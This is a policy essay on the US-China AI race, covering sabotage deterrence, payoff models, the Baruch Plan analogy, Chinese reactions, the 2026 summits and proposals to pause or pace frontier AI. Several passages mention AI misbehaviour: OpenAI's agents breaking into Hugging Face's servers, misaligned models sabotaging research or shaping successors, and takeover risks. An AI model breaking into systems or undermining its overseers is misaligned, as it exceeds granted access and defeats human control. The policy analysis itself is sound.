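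Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a war over AI. Governments have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

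Misjudgement adds to the danger. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. Governments might also fear that a rival's AI could find their submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search, but the fear alone could still make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

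In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage. They worry that officials who can't bear to lose a race will tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

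Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence by itself would expect its rivals to disable the project. They would start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every major power expects this, none has a reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that threatening sabotage requires much less of a state than winning a race, and is less likely to fail.

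Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but raise several objections:

- Sabotage can only delay AI. Chips and algorithms would keep improving elsewhere, and eventually a developer could pass today's frontier without a large data centre for anyone to attack.
- Defenders may learn to stop covert attacks. Rivals would then have only missiles, and might fire them at a nuclear power because they wrongly believed that a particular building housed a dangerous project.
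- Both governments have to believe in the threat before it works. A leader that doesn't think its rival sees AI as dangerous or decisive won't expect an attack.
- Each state would want AI that could hold off a powerful enemy. Training systems for this could make them more inclined to seek power.

If MAIM did work, both sides would slow down, so the time gained could exceed the lead. It would also make the leader's promises easier to believe, because the rival could punish a breach. But the rival keeps this power only while it can reach the leader's data centres. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project want American laboratories to be secure enough to keep Chinese hackers out. That would protect the lead from theft but also give China a deadline for sabotage. A government that wants both security and a deal may need to offer terms before its defences are complete.

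### When restraint pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that would probably win. They start with payoffs that fit the case for racing, then change them one argument at a time. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same.

| What the payoffs take into account | Neither races | This state races alone | Both race | Only the other races |
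|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

In the next row, a race between them has a lower value because racing would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Misaligned AI might take over, or someone might use aligned AI to seize power. A state might start a preventive war. Rapid change might break down the institutions a society depends on, or people might gradually hand over control to AI. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first of these dangers.

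Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much a winner would gain. A state might dominate a rival whose AI was 15 steps behind, but not one whose AI was a single step behind, and theft and sabotage make a lead that large hard to achieve. Finally, they assign a higher value to mutual restraint, because states that cooperate could reduce the dangers and would be less likely to go to war.

With the payoffs in the last row, each state does best by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. The authors ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, but this threshold depends heavily on their size. If falling behind a racing rival were worth −5 instead of 0, the chance would have to exceed three in four. As in the earlier models of races, a state that regards its rival's victory as a disaster is much harder to persuade to hold back.

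Most of the change comes from the last step, which assumes that cooperation achieves its intended benefits. The table also gives both states the same payoffs, so it doesn't account for the lead. A leader with a seven-month lead would risk less by holding back first, because it would have time to resume if the rival kept going. But it might also gain more by racing while the rival held back.

One argument for racing is that the other side is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted this in 2025 because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published the weights of strong models. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do. They think the story of a race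 to superintelligence comes mostly from Americans and could push China into one, which would expose the United States to the risks of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI altogether.

This is better evidence of the Chinese government's aims than of Chinese companies' speed. Those companies have stayed within months of the frontier whatever their government intends, so American negotiators would have to ask China to restrain an industry that is already moving fast.

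### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a longer lead in a decisive technology, the atomic bomb, and offered terms to the Soviet Union. It tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, 49 months before the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

In March 1946 a group led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

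Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Only the United States had any stocks. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

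Soviet leaders had several reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. They would have had to open their mines and factories to inspectors and give up their own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build bombs. Soviet leaders also expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in the international authority the plan would create. And Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered an all-out effort two weeks after Hiroshima, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, so he might have rejected even generous terms.

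The Americans didn't trust the Soviet Union either. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm. In July 1946, during negotiations over the offer, the United States tested two more atomic bombs in the Pacific.

The American nuclear monopoly brought few concessions. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister conceded little and joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin was stubborn partly to show that the bomb couldn't intimidate him. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The bomb may have deterred him from attacking Western Europe, but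 nobody knows whether he wanted to.

The United States also did not try to impose its terms by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, argued that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any hostile state's attempt to build a bomb. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and a war would have been terrible even for the winner.

Americans also overestimated how long their lead would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

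| | The nuclear monopoly | The American lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 49 months | About seven months |
| What the leader could gain from it | More bombs, built slowly | Possibly faster and faster AI research |
| What inspectors could check | Mines and large plants | Data centres, but not new algorithms |
| The rival's protection | A huge army in Europe | Nuclear weapons |
| The danger of the rival's own technology to itself | Mostly accidents | Possible loss of control over its AI |

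The last row is the best reason to expect a different result with AI. Stalin had no reason to think that a Soviet bomb would escape and turn on him, so a ban offered him little protection from his own project. China's own AI might turn on it, so China could gain from slowing down even if it trusted none of the United States' promises. The other rows are less encouraging, because the lead is much shorter this time, the rival is better protected, and a leader whose AI speeds up its own research would find it easier to break a promise.

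The Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and missiles in 1972, but by then it could already destroy American cities. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, which the Soviet Union also joined as a nuclear power. The states that gave up the bomb were weaker countries. This history gives some support to the idea that a dominant state can set terms for weaker ones, but little reason to think its main rival will accept them.

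### How China reads American calls to slow down

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked the United States to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation. Chinese commentators concluded that the slowdown was aimed at China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes several experts who saw no real disagreement between Amodei and the American officials who rejected a moratorium. The experts thought both wanted to contain China.

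The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the newspaper that a leader starts asking its competitors to slow down once its advantage becomes hard to keep. Ma predicted that no company would slow down itself. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage.

A day later the website Huxiu published a more detailed argument, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (Li Yuhua, 2026). The title compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li Yuhua expects that if China joined, it would have to accept model tests, monitoring of its computing power and outside verification, probably based on standards American companies had already written. These terms could limit its ability to catch up. If China stayed out, the United States could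 accuse it of refusing responsibility for AI safety.

Li Yuhua also attributes commercial motives to each company. For example, a slower race would give OpenAI more time to earn back what it spent on its current models and give Elon Musk's xAI a chance to catch up.

Newspaper experts and online essays don't decide Chinese policy, and the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded in more general terms, saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. But the suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei does want the United States to stay ahead and has proposed slowing down while making it harder for China to catch up. To a Chinese official, this could look much like Baruch's plan, in which the Soviet Union would have stopped first and the United States would have kept its advantage until later.

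Other Chinese writing suggests that the Communist Party takes the danger seriously. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

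This could make a deal easier, because a government that fears losing control of its own AI gains more from slowing down. It could also make a long American lead more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubted a preventive war first because they thought governments would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but this essay is evidence that influential people in China don't dismiss it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

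Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, after talks between their officials that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due in November. According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

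The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and neither side promised to slow down. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xi said that people must keep the technology under control.

The incident channel could still help with oversight. If a Chinese company's agents broke into American servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, a prompt warning could keep the United States from mistaking an accident for an attack. But OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. A government can't warn its rival about an incident that its own companies haven't noticed or haven't reported. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would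 happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A leader gives up little by sharing this kind of safety knowledge. After the meeting, he said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

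Trump and Xi still disagreed on broader rules at Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The American rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres took effect the same day. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new chip curbs to strain the improved relationship.

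The summits were therefore a poor test of whether China would accept American terms, because the United States didn't propose any limits on AI development. China, which was behind, asked for coordination, and the United States turned down global rules. Xi's request may be sincere, but he also had little to lose by making it, because rules that slow frontier AI development restrict the leader most. Gromyko's ban would similarly have destroyed only American bombs.

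## What do proposals to pause or pace AI require of a lead?

The two summits set no limits on AI development, so an American slowdown would have to begin without China. Under some proposals, the United States would slow down anyway and use up some of its lead. Others call for an agreement with China that would make a lead unnecessary, but would need much stricter checks. If Chinese laboratories kept about 53% of their pace without new American work to copy, as estimated earlier, each month of American delay would shorten the lead by about half a month.

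### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

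The pause would have restricted OpenAI most. Its rivals could have kept training until they matched GPT-4, so a company six months behind could have caught up without breaking the terms. Any limit set at the leader's current level would likewise let followers catch up before it restricted them.

According to the AI Futures Project, the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Developing these tools uses up none of the lead, but they won't slow anyone down until a government decides to use them.

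Pacing AI would mean going faster or slower depending on what institutions can handle. This appeals to some people who reject a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, but he also says nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which he said people needn't take strictly in order:

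1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

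The first step uses up almost none of the lead, because evaluators who only watch don't slow the work. They are still useful, because rivals have little reason to believe that a company is slowing down unless an independent party can confirm it. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The second step uses up the lead, and only the third could stop China from gaining on the United States in the meantime.

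Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Those supervisors have legal powers but can still fail. The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them in time. An evaluator who can only report problems would depend even more on others to act.

### Five principles for a law

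Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
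- **Embedded evaluators.** The first of the September steps becomes compulsory.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen this substantially.
- **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed the new law, as Mowshowitz reports.

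Evaluators inside the companies could enforce the waiting period, though they would have to judge whether each use of a model counts as AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a wait of about nine months, which it thinks would have two further benefits. The public would probably get a new model before its developer used it for research, so outsiders could find its faults first. A misaligned model would also have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage research or shape its successor.

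Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the later milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. On that estimate, the wait would use up about two to three months of lead. Amodei wants to compensate with tighter chip controls, better security and action against distillation, and he supports three chip bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). If those measures set China back by three months, they would offset the lead lost to the wait.

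### Capping research compute

Larsen and Dean propose slowing research by limiting the computing power companies can use for it. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the results fed into training. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

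The chips would stay in use. In one example, the share of computing power used to improve capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

A company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as safety research, and much research is both. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities at all towards the limit. The AI Futures Project instead proposes that the government make companies spend, say, 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make that research less relevant to their real systems. Chinese laboratories could also read any capabilities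 research published this way.

A 15% cap might delay the intelligence explosion by a year, but it would use up about six months of a seven-month lead. Larsen and Dean think even that year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to reach a more lasting agreement.

A government that doesn't want to give up some of its lead in advance could make the limit conditional. IFP proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to other work, such as applying the AI they already have. This uses up no lead unless companies cross a threshold, but someone has to notice in time when they do.

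### Why not wait for a safety case?

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. Under safety-case pacing, a company that couldn't convince outside auditors would have to stop until it had dealt with their concerns.

In August the AI Futures Project described its ideal system, in which independent assessors would estimate the risk each company was running and the government would set a maximum. In the project's example, racing carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the United States could reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. With three leading companies, the limit would be roughly 1% a month for each, for a combined risk of 40% after 17 months. American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The example's limit is much looser because it is based on how far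 the lead lets the United States reduce the risk, not on how much risk people would accept.

By the end of November the project had published an argument against relying on safety cases for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives several reasons:

- Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve.
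- A company that stops only when a model looks dangerous is like a driver who brakes only near the edge of a cliff. The brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.
- Someone could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, before its developer deployed it.
- Governments find it hard to trust a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now proves that it is serious and leaves more time to negotiate.

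Requiring a safety case also makes it hard to predict how much of a lead will be used up. A 15% cap delays the leader by a roughly predictable number of months, while auditors might approve every model without delay or hold one back for longer than the whole lead. If they held one back that long, the government would have to overrule them or let China take the lead.

Safety cases still have an advantage over a cap on computing power. If a company catches a model trying to corrupt its successor, it should stop using that model, and a cap doesn't require this. Westover accepts that governments need risk assessments to decide how fast to go, but objects to making everything depend on them before the science is ready.

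### Agreements that would make a lead unnecessary

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project would like events to go. The American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. As in Greenblatt's Plan A, neither country needs to be ahead, because both slow down.

An agreement between rival states needs stronger checks than a domestic law, because a government can do things that a company can't, such as tampering with hardware or building a secret data centre. The project's methods include:

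- Auditors work inside the companies of both countries.
- Companies publish all their AI research, so a rival can see what they are working on.
- Devices on data-centre networks monitor the traffic between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers requires much less, so inspectors can tell the two apart.
- Both sides modify their data centres so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones.

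Chips would pile up during a long slowdown, and if the agreement collapsed, both sides could use them to race very fast. The project therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that the chips would be destroyed before either side could use them in such a race.

Under Plan S, a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely. Everyone would keep today's safe uses of AI. The treaty would limit the computation used in each training run and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would track AI chips and verify how they were used. Some of the plan's supporters hope to gain more than 25 years.

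Tracking chips could work as a way to enforce a treaty limit on training runs, but it might not be enough as training methods improve. Suppose the treaty bans runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. An Nvidia H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so one chip would need almost 80 years to reach the limit. A violator would need about 1,000 chips to reach it in a month, and inspectors could hope to find that many. But if better methods cut the computation needed for the same capability to a third each year, after five years a violator could train an equally capable model in a month with only four chips.

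Both plans therefore try to slow research as well. In replies to Plan A's announcement, critics argued that publishing every idea would help someone discover a much more efficient method, and said they would rather punish researchers for spreading such knowledge. A member of the project answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Another reader pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories in private, both governments would learn of any such method and either could secretly use it.

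Neither plan needs a lead once it is in force, but negotiating one takes time. The talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban began almost five years earlier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing while they talked, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Lifland similarly wants to begin with an immediate American pause in AI research, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. During that pause, only the lead would protect the United States, and it would do so for about a year at most.

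### Plan B: as slowly as possible without losing

If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, and try to slow China down at the same time. Westover describes slowing China down as sabotage to gain a larger lead to use for safety work.

This plan depends entirely on the lead and on knowing how long it is. Suppose the lead gives the United States 12 months, but American intelligence could be wrong by four. A careful government would plan for eight. If it had already paused for six months of talks, it would have only two left. Sabotage that set China back by a year would give the United States much more time, but could start a war. And if China discovered during the talks that the United States was preparing to sabotage it, the talks would probably fail.

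The table compares the proposals, using the same rate of half a month of lead for each month of American delay.

| Proposal | Who must take part | How much lead it uses up | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | All laboratories near the frontier | Up to six months of OpenAI's lead at the time | Public pause, with no detailed method |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Leading American companies | About 2 to 3 months | Evaluators inside companies judge how staff use new models |
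| 15% cap on research compute | Leading American companies | About 6 months | Auditors verify records of what the chips did |
| Safety cases | Leading American companies | Anything from none to all of it | Auditors judge each company's argument |
| Plan A | The United States, China and eventually others | None while both comply | Auditors, public research, and devices on networks |
| Plan S | A coalition led by the United States and China | None while both comply | Chip tracking, checks on chip use, and monitoring of research |
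| Plan B | The US government and American companies | All of it, apart from a margin for error | American enforcement at home and intelligence about China |

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, uses up no lead at all. According to Mascellino, the companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to four layers of control:

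1. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it doesn't hack other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The second layer might have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because a team with that job could have noticed OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests. But the accord creates no legal duties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

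Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by early December, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they add:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
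- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model. That requirement alone wouldn't have covered the unreleased model that led the Hugging Face attack.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

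The last of these comes closest to pacing, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Some members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to be able to automate all coding before then.

### What antitrust law allows

Companies could slow down without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition is dangerous.

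On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

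Each company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and publish what it is doing. But as the earlier example of firms A and B showed, a company that slows down alone can use only its lead over its domestic rivals. Competitors can probably also share safety research at much lower legal risk than agreeing on release dates would carry. A law that makes every company wait avoids the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government, not agreeing with each other. Antitrust law therefore makes the government's help more important if the United States wants to use its lead over China.

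### Objections to slowing down

The most common worry about an international agreement is that somebody will cheat in secret. Chip tracking can't rule this out, but a small secret project would be slow. Under the earlier square-root rule, a project with 1% of a leading laboratory's computing power would need ten years to do what the laboratory does in one. With 5%, it would need about four and a half years. The rule may not hold for such small shares, and a better training method would shorten both figures. Still, the project would have to stay hidden for years, which would give inspectors many chances to find it. Under a purely American slowdown, a Chinese project could proceed openly.

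Delay would also postpone AI's benefits, which Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. A year's delay would then lead to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented, but it would save more lives than that on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

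wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears a much bigger loss. In this view AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and a pause would end that momentum for good. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this hard to believe, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that is so valuable. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Investors could well stay away for some years after a full halt. A compute cap carries less of this risk, since it leaves companies with more computing power to sell.

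Other critics suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves from competition. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". The objection applies to some measures more than others. Compulsory audits and licensed testing cost a small company a larger share of its budget, and regulators who judge safety cases might favour firms they know. A percentage cap on compute would leave a company with five times as many chips as a rival still five times ahead. But a waiting period would hold back only companies with much more capable new models, and so help smaller rivals catch up.

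Slowing down may also be politically impossible. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University, whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate, having seen what happened when they did nothing. Leicht expects governments to try pacing eventually, after more accidents or a frightening burst of progress. He warns that officials will use flawed methods if nobody has worked out good ones by then.

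Carlsmith (2026) examines capability restraint, the ability to hold back AI development, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A government can build this ability before it has enough support to use it. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with trials in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research while auditors learn to check their records. Such trials would shorten the lead only slightly. If an accident then increased political support for a slowdown, the government could slow the leading companies within weeks, instead of spending the first months of a short lead hiring auditors and deciding what to measure.
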